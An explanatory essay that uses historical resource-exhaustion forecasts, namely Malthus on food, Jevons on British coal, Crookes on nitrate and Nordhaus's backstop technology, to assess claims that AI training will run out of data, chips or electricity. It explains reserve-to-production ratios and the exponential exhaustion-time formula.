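# Peak oil and other resource-exhaustion forecasts as precedents for limits on AI data, chips and power

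## How a resource-exhaustion forecast works

A resource-exhaustion forecast predicts that the supply of some input will run out, peak or stop growing by a certain date, so that whatever depends on the input must stop growing too. People have made such forecasts about food, coal, nitrate, oil and metals for more than two centuries, and about artificial intelligence since 2022. ArnoldIT's *AI and Data Exhaustion* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, likened human writing to a fossil fuel and announced "peak data". Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, warned that data centres could outgrow the American grid. The usual reply is that people said the same of oil, and Ferguson and Levin (2024) make this argument at length in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*. Most of these predictions rest on a calculation simple enough to do by hand.

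### What AI training needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers train to pick up patterns in text by running an enormous number of small calculations. Most of the text comes from the public web, and developers count it in tokens, pieces of words that average about 0.8 of an English word each. The calculations run on specialised chips, hundreds of thousands of them for a leading model. Electricity powers the chips and the equipment that cools them. Less than half the power that an AI data centre draws reaches the chips, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). An input wall is a predicted point at which a lack of data, chips or electricity stops the growth of training.

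Training takes more data, chips and power each year because bigger training runs have produced better models. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the amount of computing and text used to train it. To use more computing efficiently, developers also need a larger dataset. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, while a separate count by Epoch AI gives 3.7. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled each year. It has grown more slowly than computing partly because chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year, and partly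 because developers let training runs go on for longer.

### Stocks, flows and reserves

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the copper in the ground. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the 23 million tonnes of copper mined in a year. Text on the web is close to a stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the part indexed by search engines held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, and assumed that it grows by at most 10% a year. Electricity is a flow. Using a gigawatt today does not reduce the supply available tomorrow, so electricity can fall short of demand but cannot run out as a mine does. The shortfall may also lie in delivery and have little to do with generation, as Gillett (2026) argues of the United States in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Chip production is a flow, and the chips that accumulate in data centres are a stock.

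The size of a mineral stock depends on whether one counts resources or reserves. Resources are all of a material that may exist in extractable form, including deposits that nobody has found or could yet mine at a profit. Reserves are the much smaller part that geologists have located and that companies could extract profitably at today's prices with today's technology. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), an entry in the US Geological Survey's annual summaries, lists world copper reserves of 980 million tonnes. The Survey estimates copper resources at about 5 billion tonnes, including 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits.

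The reserve-to-production ratio, or R/P, is reserves divided by a year's output. For copper it is 980 divided by 23, or about 43 years. Using resources instead of reserves gives about 217 years. The lower figure does not mean that copper will run out in 43 years, because reserves are what USGS (2026) calls a "working inventory", and mining companies have little reason to pay for drilling to confirm ore they will not mine for decades. Additions to reserves from discovery, better recovery, higher prices or revised estimates are called reserve growth.

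How fast supply responds to a shortage is a separate question from how much of the resource exists. Economists measure the response by supply elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied for a 1% change in price. In a made-up example, the copper price rises by 10% and stays there. In the first year, mines add shifts and output goes up by 1%, a short-run elasticity of 0.1. Fifteen years later, new mines have opened and output is 8% higher than it would otherwise have been, a long-run elasticity of 0.8.

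The gap between the two comes from lead time, the delay between deciding to add supply and having it available. The National Mining Association, an American lobby that wants faster permits, says a new mine in the United States takes 29 years on average. Epoch AI estimates about two years for a one-gigawatt data centre, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt one online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Two years is short for heavy construction, but demand that doubles every year would quadruple in that time. A forecast of shortage can therefore be right only until the new supply arrives.

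### The exhaustion-time formula

R/P takes yearly use as constant, which it seldom is. A fixed-stock forecast is an exhaustion forecast that divides a supply treated as given by current or growing use, and the version with growing use needs only a little calculus. Let R be the stock, C current yearly use and g the growth rate of use, written as a fraction, so that 3.5% is 0.035. After t years, use runs at C·e^(gt) a year. Adding up all use between now and year T gives

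total use = (C/g) · (e^(gT) − 1)

The stock is gone when this total equals R. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives e^(gT) = 1 + gR/C, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the exhaustion time:

T = ln(1 + gR/C) / g

The physicist Albert Bartlett made the formula widely known. His 1978 paper *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* set out the derivation and repeated a description of the result as "the best-kept scientific secret of the century". He later found that R. T. Robiscoe had published it in 1973. It had also appeared in 1972, in a note to a table in *The Limits to Growth*, a book in which a team modelled the future of the world economy for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people.

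If a stock equals 100 years of current use (R/C = 100) and use grows by 3.5% a year, the stock lasts about 43 years. Here 1 + gR/C is 4.5, and its natural logarithm, about 1.504, is divided by 0.035. Doubling the stock raises the logarithm to that of 8, about 2.079, and the lifetime to about 59 years, so the second hundred years' worth of material adds only about 16 years.

| Stock, in years of current use | Lasts at 1% growth | Lasts at 3.5% growth | Lasts at 7% growth |
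|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 years | 43 years | 30 years |
| 200 | 110 years | 59 years | 39 years |
| 500 | 179 years | 83 years | 51 years |
| 1,000 | 240 years | 102 years | 61 years |

Geologists may be wrong about the stock by a factor of two, or even five, and the exhaustion date moves by only a few decades. This is because use growing at 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years, and each doubling period consumes slightly more than all the years before it put together. This is the best argument that defenders of such forecasts have. The Limits to Growth, a report for the Club of Rome, illustrates it with chromium. Known reserves would last 420 years at the then-current rate of use, one of the longest lifetimes of any mineral the report listed, but only 95 years if use grew at 2.6% a year. With that growth, five times the reserves would last 154 years.

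This calculation depends heavily on the growth rate. At 1.75% growth instead of 3.5%, the original 100-year stock lasts 58 years, almost as long as the doubled stock lasts at 3.5%.

A different formula applies when use does not destroy the material. The stock then runs short when a single year's demand exceeds all of it. The condition is C·e^(gT) = R, which gives T = ln(R/C)/g, or about 132 years for the 100-year stock at 3.5% growth. The Club of Rome team also calculated that if industry recycled every scrap of chromium, demand would exceed supply after 235 years. Training text is also reusable, since training one model on a page leaves the page intact for the next. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimated the year in which a single training dataset would be as large as the whole usable stock of public text, rather than adding up the text used by successive models.

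### What the calculation holds fixed

Both formulas leave out most of what happens when something becomes scarce. They assume that nobody finds more than the original stock R, that miners never learn to work poorer ore, that manufacturers never learn to use less, and that consumption keeps to its trend until the end. Bartlett openly stated the last assumption, writing that consumption grows at a constant rate until nothing is left, "whereupon the rate of consumption falls abruptly to zero". He justified it by saying that the economic system aims for steady growth, which makes his calculation more a test of whether that aim is achievable than a prediction of what people will do.

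Price is also missing, and it connects the other missing factors. A rising price funds exploration and research into poorer deposits, and it gives buyers a reason to use less or switch to something else. Sometimes a substitute limits how high the price can go. If desalination plants could supply any quantity of fresh water at a dollar a cubic metre, no one near the sea would pay two dollars for river water. Economists use the term backstop technology for a substitute that is available in very large amounts at a known and usually higher cost. Price cannot protect a resource under open access, such as fish on the high seas, where anyone may take from it and nobody can gain by leaving some for later. A high price also doesn't always mean that the material is scarce in nature. It may reflect political scarcity, a shortage caused by conflict or by a government's or cartel's restrictions. The Club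 of Rome team anticipated this. They pointed to Middle Eastern pressure on oil prices and suggested that political trouble between producing and consuming countries might arrive long before minerals became prohibitively expensive.

Copper gives an idea of how much the assumptions matter. In 1970 the world had about 280 million tonnes of known reserves, which the Club of Rome table converted into 36 years at constant use, 21 years at the projected growth of 4.6%, and 48 years if reserves turned out to be five times as large. The last of these dates was 2018. Since 1970, according to USGS, miners have extracted about 712 million tonnes, and reserves in 2024 stood at 980 million. Together that is six times the 1970 figure. Yet the larger stock would not have been enough by itself. Had use really grown by 4.6% a year, it would have added up to nearly 1,900 million tonnes by 2024, more than the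 1,700 million that companies have mined or hold in reserve. It grew at roughly half that rate. (Faster growth would also have paid for more exploration, so the two errors are not independent.)

### Four claims that people run together

The Club of Rome team also thought the formula was unrealistic, and they built a computer model of a mineral like chromium in which prices, mining techniques and substitution could change. Its results help separate four claims that people tend to lump together as "running out".

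A forecast of exhaustion need not mean that the resource will literally be used up. In the model, about 5% of the original chromium was still in the ground after 125 years, but it was too expensive for anyone to want. Doubling the reserves delayed that point by only 20 years, so a larger stock still had little effect under the more realistic assumptions.

Another claim is that output will peak. In the model, yearly use followed a bell-shaped curve, rising for decades and then declining while a lot of ore was left. A peak alone is poor evidence of scarcity, because output also falls when demand falls.

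A forecast can also claim that costs will rise, which can happen while plenty of the resource is left. In the model, the price of chromium stayed low while better technique made up for poorer ore, then rose slowly and then steeply. The team made this kind of claim about minerals in general when it concluded that most of the important ones would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years. Ferguson and Levin concede a similar claim about AI when they agree that cheap data is about to run out.

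Finally, growth may slow even while supply keeps increasing. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only while much of the world's AI computing power belongs to others. Epoch AI argues that once the two companies hold most of it, their growth will depend much more directly on how fast total production of computing power expands. Growth can also slow without any shortage if training runs stop getting longer. Developers have been making their runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and the leading runs will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in computing power used for training since 2018 to longer runs, so the total may grow more slowly after that unless developers compensate with more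 chips.

Headlines blur these claims. Amir (2026) is titled *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*, but the forecast it covers, by the research firm Gartner, is that access to power might become AI's main constraint by 2030. Horton's title refers to AI running out of power, but her argument is about growth. She starts from a projection that American AI data centres will go from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030, extends the same growth rate to reach 500 gigawatts in 2035, and concludes that companies must invest in energy infrastructure much sooner than they are doing. One can object that demand will not keep growing at that rate for ten years. The fact that the world never ran out of oil does not refute her argument, because supply can grow more slowly than buyers would like for several years even when plenty of oil remains.

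## Malthus on food and Jevons on British coal, 1798 to 1913

The oldest of the famous forecasts is from Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that food production grows more slowly than population, not that food would run out. He wrote that unchecked population increases "in a geometrical ratio", multiplying by the same factor in every period, while subsistence increases "only in an arithmetical ratio", adding the same amount each period (quoted from the Modern History Sourcebook reprint).

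In Malthus's example, Britain starts with 7 million people and enough food for them. The population doubles every 25 years, as America's had been doing, while farmers add enough food for another 7 million people in each 25 years. After the first 25 years there is food for all 14 million people. After 50 years there are 28 million people and food for 21 million, and after a century there are 112 million people and food for 35 million. Different figures would only change the date of the shortage, because growth by a steady percentage eventually overtakes growth by a fixed amount. Malthus expected poverty to keep the population from reaching 112 million, through hunger and disease (his "positive" checks) and through later marriage (a "preventive" one).

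### Why the argument fitted the past better than the future

Economists usually turn this into a small model, which *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany from 1730 to 1870, sets out. Let w be the logarithm of the real wage, p the logarithm of population, α the level of technology, and b and d the birth and death rates:

w = α − βp

b = c₁ + γw

d = c₂ − δw

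More people on the same land means lower wages. Higher wages mean more births and fewer deaths, and population changes each year by b − d. It stops changing when births equal deaths, which happens at the wage

w* = (c₂ − c₁) / (γ + δ)

Technology does not appear in this expression. A better plough raises wages for a while, so more children survive, and the growing population pushes the wage back to w*. The lasting effect is a larger population, p* = (α − w*)/β, living no better than before. *The economics of early inequality* reaches the same result for early societies, where a better climate eventually increases the population but not the food per person. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested the prediction in 2011 on data for the years 1 to 1500. They found that countries with more productive land and more advanced technology had denser populations but not measurably higher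 incomes.

Malthus described most of history well, but his description was ceasing to hold when he published it. Great Britain's population more than tripled between 1801 and 1901 while living standards rose. His model allows for this if technology improves faster than births can rise in response, or if people stop having more children as they get richer. Both happened over the century. Population growth may itself have helped. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits Ester Boserup, an economist of farming, with first establishing that larger populations stimulate technical change, a link missing from Malthus's model. *Internal consistency of demographic assumptions in the shared socioeconomic pathways* reviews work by other economists who hold that enough investment in people's skills can make up for a shortage of physical capital.

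Britain also began to rely less on its own farmland. In 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, and it increasingly bought food from abroad with money from manufacturing. Because the factories ran on coal, it seemed to some that the Malthusian limit was now the supply of coal rather than of land.

### The Coal Question

William Stanley Jevons was a tutor in his late twenties at Owens College, Manchester, and his papers on economic theory had attracted little notice. According to *The Anxiety of Abundance* (Madureira, 2012), he wrote his book on coal during the summer break of 1864, apparently because the subject was popular. In *The Coal Question* (1865, second edition 1866), Jevons accepted Malthus's principle and argued that the repeal of the Corn Laws "throws us from corn upon coal". Coal was worse than corn in that a mine runs out, while a well-kept farm yields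 a crop for ever.

Jevons relied on Edward Hull of the Geological Survey, who estimated that Britain had 83,544 million tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. The deepest British mine at the time went down about 2,500 feet. Nobody in the debate disputed Hull's figure by much, but they disagreed about how fast coal consumption would grow, so their estimates of how long the coal would last ranged from one century to eleven.

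| Assumption about output | Coal lasts | Output implied for 1913 (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Hull's first sum: stays at the 1859 level | 1,100 years | 72 |
| Hull's later view: levels off at 100 million tons | 800 years | 100 |
| William Armstrong, industrialist, 1863: rises by 2.75 million tons a year | 212 years | 229 |
| Jevons: rises by 3.5% a year | just over 100 years | 500 |
| Actual output in 1913 | | 287 |

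Jevons had little data behind his 3.5% growth rate. Official returns of coal output began only in 1854. They showed average growth of 3.26% a year up to 1863, or 3.7% between the boom years of 1854 and 1861, and Jevons chose a figure in between. He checked it by projecting output backwards to 1801, which gave 10.2 million tons, close to Hull's guess of 10 million. At the same rate, output would grow from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 331 million in 1901 and 2,607 million in 1961. The total for 110 years would come to about 100,000 million tons, more than all the coal Hull had counted.

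Jevons thought rising costs would stop the growth of coal output, but readers then and since have taken his figures as a prediction that the mines would be empty by about 1970. In the preface to the second edition, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and mocked people who imagined the seams swept clean like a coal-cellar. He described the 100,000 million tons as hypothetical and said output could never reach the higher figures in his table. He expected manufacturers to pay double for fuel once the average depth of working reached some 2,000 feet, with a further rise at 4,000 feet that he did not try to estimate. He thought the check on growth would be perceptible within a century, and that fuel might become expensive enough to damage British industry "perhaps within a lifetime". Lombard (2018), in *The Coal Economists*, a review of Antoine Missemer's history of the subject, notes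 that the word "exhaustion" still misleads people who take it to mean physical depletion.

This argument depended little on the size of the coal stock. Jevons wrote that 50 percent more coal would delay the climax by perhaps one generation. He also did not expect better engines to help, because they would make steam power cheaper and so raise total coal use, an effect now known as the Jevons paradox.

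### Why he ruled out substitutes

Jevons examined the alternatives to coal at length, and many of his objections were sound in 1865. Wind was irregular and so weak that the Dowlais ironworks in Wales alone would have needed about 1,000 large windmills. Water power was steady and cheap but tied the factory to the river. Tidal basins silted up. Replacing coal with timber would have required forests two and a half times the country's area. Electricity could transmit power but had to be generated from another source, which at the time meant a steam engine. Hydrogen made with electricity from windmills, which a writer to *The Times* had proposed, was too bulky to store and leaked from pipes.

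Jevons gave petroleum one paragraph. He granted that it was better than coal for many purposes and could replace it, but it cost about £15 a ton, while the best coal cost 9 shillings loaded on ship at Newcastle, and its natural supply seemed "far more limited and uncertain". He thought petroleum was a distillate of coal, so making more of it artificially would only use up coal faster. The American oil industry was then six years old, and Jevons treated its early prices and output as fixed properties of petroleum, which is the mistake of treating reserves as resources.

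Jevons thought importing coal was commercially absurd, because keeping Britain supplied would take 1,200 colliers the size of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, and American coal would cost British manufacturers eight to twelve times what they were used to paying.

Jevons conceded that someone might one day collect the sun's rays or find a new source of power, but his concern was Britain's position relative to other countries. Britain led the world because it had more cheap coal in use than all other countries put together, and it had no reason to expect a special share of whatever replaced coal. Even a perfect substitute would help its rivals as much as it helped Britain, so it could save the British economy without preserving the country's lead.

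### The royal commission

Within a year of the book's publication, John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and MP, cited it in the Commons, and William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, took up its one practical proposal, to pay down the national debt while coal was cheap. Gladstone's opponents objected, and the government appointed a royal commission to estimate how much coal Britain had left. According to Madureira, the commission's members included some of the best-known opponents of the scarcity thesis, among them a colliery owner, and Jevons had only a marginal role in the inquiry.

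The commission reported in 1871 that Britain had 90.2 billion tons in known coalfields and probably another 56.2 billion in hidden ones, enough for 360 years. Its forecast was much longer than Jevons's one century mainly because it assumed slower growth. Its larger estimate of the stock made little difference, since at 3.5% growth all 146 billion tons would have lasted about 118 years instead of 102. Richard Price-Williams, whom the commission consulted, argued that output had risen so fast because Britain was adopting steam power for the first time, which could happen only once. *Jevons' coal question* (2011), an essay on Resilience, a website about energy and resource limits, quotes his account and finds that he was right, since growth in coal consumption tapered off from the 1880s.

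The report did not calm fears at first. Coal prices jumped in the year it appeared, and the Commons appointed another committee to investigate why coal was expensive and scarce. Fears faded only in the 1880s, when prices fell.

### The peak of 1913

British coal output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, or 287 million long tons, the unit Jevons used. Jevons's curve gives 500 million long tons for that year. Britain exported nearly a third of its 1913 output. After 1913 output fell by about 2% a year until the late 1940s.

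Much of what happened in British coal mines before the peak fits Jevons's account. By Resilience's figures, the number of miners rose from 315,000 in 1865 to 1.13 million in 1913, while output per hour of labour fell from about 0.14 tons to 0.11. Miners were working deeper and thinner seams, and the industry grew only by hiring more of them. By 1913 they made up roughly 2.5% of the population.

The falling productivity had causes besides geology. Coal-cutting machines had existed since before 1880, yet in 1913 they cut only 8.5% of British coal. Mine owners and inspectors distrusted electricity long after German and Belgian mines had adopted it. German output per hour overtook British output after 1910 and was 23.6% higher by 1935. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries were working different seams, but it suggests that British coal cost more than depth alone required.

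The timing owed a good deal to war and politics. From 1914 the army took miners away. After the war Germany sent free coal to France and Italy as reparations, and British exporters lost customers they never won back. The Royal Navy switched to oil. British manufacturers also learned to use less coal. The economist Hans Singer, who revisited the question in 1941, calculated that between 1924 and 1935 economies and substitution cut industrial coal use by 28% from what it would otherwise have been. By the last quarter of 1925, 73% of the coal from British mines was being produced at a loss.

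Madureira concludes that price competition from other energy sources, domestic and imported, caused the decline, not depletion. Resilience gives geology an important part but not the leading one. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because thin, deep seams hurt the industry by raising the price of its coal. Productivity recovered from the 1920s while output kept falling, which favours demand as the main cause after the war, since an industry held back only by rising costs should have revived as its costs improved. This evidence is not conclusive, because closing the worst pits would by itself raise average productivity.

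Later history supports the same conclusion. The state nationalised the mines in 1947 and invested heavily, and output rose for a decade before cheap imported oil undercut coal. The industry has now almost ceased to exist. The government's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (DUKES, 2026) puts British production in 2025 at 120,000 tonnes. The most recent official estimate, from 2024, is that about 3.8 billion tonnes remain economically recoverable, which gives a reserve-to-production ratio of nearly 32,000 years.

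### How much Jevons got right

Jevons was wrong about the growth rate of British coal output, which grew by about 2.4% a year from 1861 to 1913. Madureira points out that Armstrong's straight line, though too low, came closer than Jevons's curve. Price-Williams had the better theory of why. Jevons's decade of figures from the middle of the railway boom was not enough to support a projection for a century.

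Jevons's actual forecast was much more accurate than the curve. In a passage that critics seldom quote, he supposed that the check might come within half a century, when consumption would "probably be three or four times what it now is". Output in 1913 was 3.1 times that of 1864. He deserves some credit for this, but not too much, because he offered it as a supposition and elsewhere allowed a full century. He was also right that rising labour costs underground would come first, although he did not foresee how slowly the owners would mechanise or that a war would determine the date.

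Britain did lose its industrial lead. Jevons had said that other countries' coal output would approach and then pass Britain's, and the United States went ahead at the end of the 1890s. It is less clear whether coal was the reason Britain lost its lead. Almost everyone in the 1860s believed that industrial power rested on coal, but Madureira notes that economic historians using statistical models have since questioned the link. Given its population and land, the United States might well have overtaken Britain anyway.

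Jevons was plainly wrong about substitutes, and this undid his account of the consequences. He assumed that coal consumption measured the nation's industry, so that a limit on coal was a limit on industry. He expected that once growth stopped, the British would have to sink into poverty or watch their young people emigrate every year. Instead the economy expanded between the wars without burning more coal, and then moved to oil and gas. He was right about the peak, which required only that British coal become expensive compared with its rivals, but the decline he feared required that nothing else could replace coal.

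Resilience suggests that Jevons may yet prove right if his argument is applied to all fossil fuels, since North Sea oil and gas have peaked too. That was a reasonable worry in 2011. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024, and DUKES lists gas, nuclear power and renewables as the sources that replaced coal. Britain imports most of the coal it still uses, and a third of those imports come from Colombia.

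## Crookes's 1898 warning of a nitrogen famine and the Haber–Bosch process

A generation after Jevons wrote about coal, the British chemist William Crookes warned in his *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898) that people who lived on bread would run short of wheat in about 1931. Three days later The Spectator compared his speech to Jevons's predictions. Crookes had made the comparison himself, saying that exhausting the world's fixed nitrogen, the basis of fertiliser, mattered far more than exhausting British coal. Unlike Jevons, who had considered the substitutes for coal and ruled them out, Crookes named a substitute for the material he expected to run out and called on chemists to develop it.

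### Wheat and nitrate

Crookes counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", meaning Europeans and people of European descent overseas. He worried openly that they would lose their dominance to peoples who ate rice, maize or millet, grains he did not think could replace wheat. Each bread-eater needed 4.5 bushels of wheat a year, including seed. Average harvests already fell short of that, but a run of unusually good ones had hidden the gap. Crookes reviewed the wheat-growing countries and concluded that together they could add at most 100 million acres.

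| | 1898 | 1931, with all spare land in use |
|---|---|---|
| Bread-eaters | 516.5 million | 746.5 million |
| Wheat needed, at 4.5 bushels each | 2,324 million bushels | 3,359 million bushels |
| Wheat land | 163 million acres | 263 million acres |
| Harvest, at 12.7 bushels an acre | 2,070 million bushels | 3,340 million bushels |

Crookes expected no new wheat land to be left after 1931, so farmers would have to get more from each acre. Wheat needs nitrogen above all. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can use it only in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate, which chemists call fixed nitrogen. At Rothamsted, an English experimental farm, a field had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure, and 36.4 over the next thirteen with 560 pounds of sodium nitrate on each acre. Crookes calculated that each extra bushel took about 23 pounds of nitrate, so raising the world's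 yield from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20 would take 12 million tons a year.

Only the deserts of northern Chile had nitrate on anything like this scale, and they exported about 1.2 million tons a year. Local experts thought the good ore would last 20 to 30 years at that rate. Crookes thought the supply might last 50 years if poorer ore became usable, but only four at the rate that wheat would require.

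Crookes made his forecast conditional, telling his audience that "it is the chemist who must come to the rescue" by fixing nitrogen from the air. When he turned the address into a book in 1899, he called it "a warning rather than ... a prophecy". In the preface, which Crookes (1917) reprinted in *The Wheat Problem*, he also invited critics to stone him as a false prophet if he turned out to be wrong after "another generation of wasteful culture".

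Crookes had shown in 1892 that a strong electric discharge makes the nitrogen in air burn, producing acids that can be turned into nitrate. He estimated from the physicist Lord Rayleigh's laboratory measurements that making a ton of nitrate this way would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours. That much hydroelectric power from Niagara Falls cost about £3 8s. Crookes put the cost of the nitrate at no more than £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

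Crookes also rightly asked whether he was only moving the shortage from nitrate to electricity, but his answer was wrong. He said Niagara alone could power the production of 12 million tons of nitrate a year without losing much of its flow. By his own figures, this would take a constant supply of about 19 gigawatts, more than three times what the entire river could provide.

### How chemists fixed nitrogen

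The method Crookes favoured was the first to succeed commercially, as Travis (2015) recounts in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*. In 1903 the Norwegians Kristian Birkeland, a physicist, and Samuel Eyde, an engineer, developed a furnace in which a magnetic field spread an electric arc into a disc of flame. Air blown through the flame came out containing 2 to 3% nitric oxide, which they had to cool quickly to keep it from breaking down. The gas then took up more oxygen and dissolved in water to form nitric acid, from which the factory made calcium nitrate. Full-scale production began at Notodden in 1907. The process used so much electricity that it was economical only near cheap hydroelectric power.

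Another route began in 1895, three years before the address, when the German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro were looking for a new way to make cyanide for gold extraction. They found that carbides absorb nitrogen when heated. Calcium carbide, which manufacturers make from coal and lime in an electric furnace, turns into calcium cyanamide:

CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

Cyanamide releases ammonia in damp soil, and in 1901 Frank's son and a colleague suggested selling it as fertiliser. World output reached 120,000 tons a year by 1914.

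Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

This reaction gives off heat, so high temperatures break the ammonia apart again, but at low temperatures the reaction is extremely slow. At 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, Haber obtained a yield of only 0.005%. Higher pressure favours ammonia because four volumes of gas become two. Haber began using high pressure after a rival, Walther Nernst, disputed his measurements, and Haber calculated that 200 atmospheres and 600°C would yield about 8%.

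Haber's assistant Robert Le Rossignol built the apparatus. It passed the compressed gases over a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, then cooled them until the ammonia turned liquid, and sent the remaining gas back over the catalyst. This recycling allowed the process to work with a low yield on each pass. By one account, a seal gave way when Haber demonstrated the apparatus to the dye company BASF on 1 July 1909. Carl Bosch, the company's nitrogen specialist, had to leave, but his colleagues stayed and saw liquid ammonia the next day.

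Bosch then had to turn a bench-top device into a factory. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a metal so rare that the 100 grams BASF bought were probably most of the world's supply. Alwin Mittasch and his colleagues at BASF ran more than 2,000 tests and found that iron with a small additive worked well. The steel reactors were a harder problem because they kept bursting. Hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the steel and removed its carbon, which made it brittle. In 1911 Bosch solved this by lining the reactor with soft iron, which has little carbon to lose, and putting small holes in the outer steel wall to let the escaping hydrogen out. BASF opened the first plant, at Oppau on the Rhine, on 9 September 1913. It made 20 tons of ammonia a day.

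### What the war changed

The Haber–Bosch process supplied less than 2% of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen that Germany used in 1913. Chile supplied 52%, and its nitrate was still the cheapest raw material for nitric acid, which explosives manufacturers needed. Travis thinks the new process might have remained one industrial novelty among many if war had not broken out the following year.

In December 1914 the Royal Navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had warned of such a blockade in 1903. The scarcity was political, since there was still plenty of nitrate in the ground. In January 1915 the German government agreed to put six million marks into expanding ammonia production, and it later subsidised a second plant at Leuna, which began deliveries in April 1917. By the last months of the war, Oppau and Leuna together were making 650 tons a day, more than thirty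 times Oppau's initial output.

After the war, synthetic ammonia replaced Chilean nitrate as the world's main source of fixed nitrogen. By current estimates, 30% to 50% of the people alive today depend on it for food. Most ammonia plants get their hydrogen from natural gas, so the supply of fixed nitrogen now depends on the supply of energy.

### The glut of 1931

There was no wheat famine in 1931. World stocks that August were at least 300 million bushels above normal, and prices were so low that farmers were in trouble. Synthetic fertiliser had little to do with the surplus. The chemist Henry Armstrong, who had heard Crookes's 1898 address, wrote in *Future Food Supply* (1930) that synthetic ammonia had so far had little if any effect on wheat production. He blamed the glut on farmers in a few favoured regions, who were "mining" the soil for wheat. Crookes complained in 1917 that yields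 had hardly risen in twenty years, and in 1921 the world average was still only about 13.3 bushels an acre.

Yields improved somewhat during the 1920s. H. L. Russell, in *Machine Age Spoils a Prophecy*, put the gain since Crookes's time at almost half a billion bushels a year, less than half of what Crookes had wanted from fertiliser. Russell gave much of the credit for the surplus to farm machinery. Machines let a few people work very large areas, and Armstrong thought wheat was profitable in Canada only because of machinery and the amount of land available. Crookes had underestimated how much land farmers could profitably use. He had also been almost certain that the United States would be importing wheat within a generation, but it had more than it could sell.

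In 1932, according to *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975), the Stanford economist Joseph Davis examined each part of Crookes's argument to find out why it had failed. He concluded that the main obstacles to rising living standards were "political and social factors, not natural or economic limitations".

### Whether the warning brought the rescue

Crookes may still have hastened the invention of synthetic nitrogen. Travis lists Chile's monopoly and fear of exhaustion among the reasons European inventors took up the problem. In 1905 the chemist Otto Witt repeated the warning in a Berlin lecture, with Birkeland, Eyde and the head of BASF in the audience.

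But all three were already working on nitrogen. BASF had started in about 1900 because it wanted to diversify beyond dyes and expected large profits from fertiliser. Haber took up the subject in 1904 at the request of two brothers who represented an Austrian chemical company. The existing market was probably a stronger incentive than any speech, since anyone who could undercut nitrate at £7 10s a ton would have found buyers.

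Which process won, and when, depended a good deal on chance. The French chemist Henri Le Châtelier patented a high-pressure ammonia synthesis in 1901 and gave up after his apparatus exploded. Wartime spending then funded expansion on a scale that fertiliser sales might not have supported for years. But it was not just luck that somebody succeeded, because by 1909 several teams were pursuing at least three routes, two of them already in commercial use.

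This makes Crookes's forecast hard to score as a single prediction. Forecasters sometimes defend a failed warning by saying that people acted on it, but this defence works only if those actions explain why the disaster did not happen. They do not explain it in 1931, because farmers had continued the "wasteful culture" that Crookes condemned and still produced too much wheat. His forecast was wrong by the test he set in 1899.

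Crookes did much better on the longer-term question. Natural sources of fixed nitrogen could not have fed today's population, and chemists did have to make up the difference. He deserves credit for that claim, but not for the date or the estimate of available land. To be judged fairly, a forecaster should say beforehand what will happen if people respond and if they do not. Otherwise the forecaster can claim to have been right whether or not a famine occurs.

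### Nordhaus and the backstop

Economists had no standard way to fit such a substitute into a forecast until the 1970s. William Nordhaus's *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973) supplied one with the idea of a backstop technology. In his simplest example, there are R units of oil that cost nothing to pump, and demand is constant at D units a year. The oil lasts T = R/D years, after which nuclear power takes over. If a nuclear plant costs K for each unit of yearly output, the interest rate is r and the plant depreciates at rate δ, nuclear energy costs (r + δ)K per unit.

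Nobody will pay more than this for oil, so it is the oil price at the moment of the switch. Before then, owners will keep oil in the ground only if its price rises as fast as money in the bank. Working backwards from the switch gives the price in any earlier year t:

p(t) = (r + δ)K · e^(−r(T − t))

If nuclear energy costs $10 a unit, the interest rate is 10% and the oil will last 23 years, oil should sell for about $1 today. If the stock were twice as large, it would sell for 10 cents. With the original stock and nuclear energy at $5, it would sell for 50 cents. The substitute therefore affects today's oil price decades before anyone uses it.

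A backstop also changes how fast people should use the resource. If buyers respond to price, they use oil faster when it is cheaper. Nordhaus argued that this can be sensible, because a country that burns its cheap oil first can invest the savings and later use the money to build the reactors. Without a backstop, the same policy would be disastrous, since running out of something essential would mean what he called "extinction".

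The price may give little warning of the change. If extraction costs money, the part of the price that reflects scarcity can be small for a long time and then grow quickly. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the price rises by 8% in the first decade, 19% in the second and 76% in the fourth.

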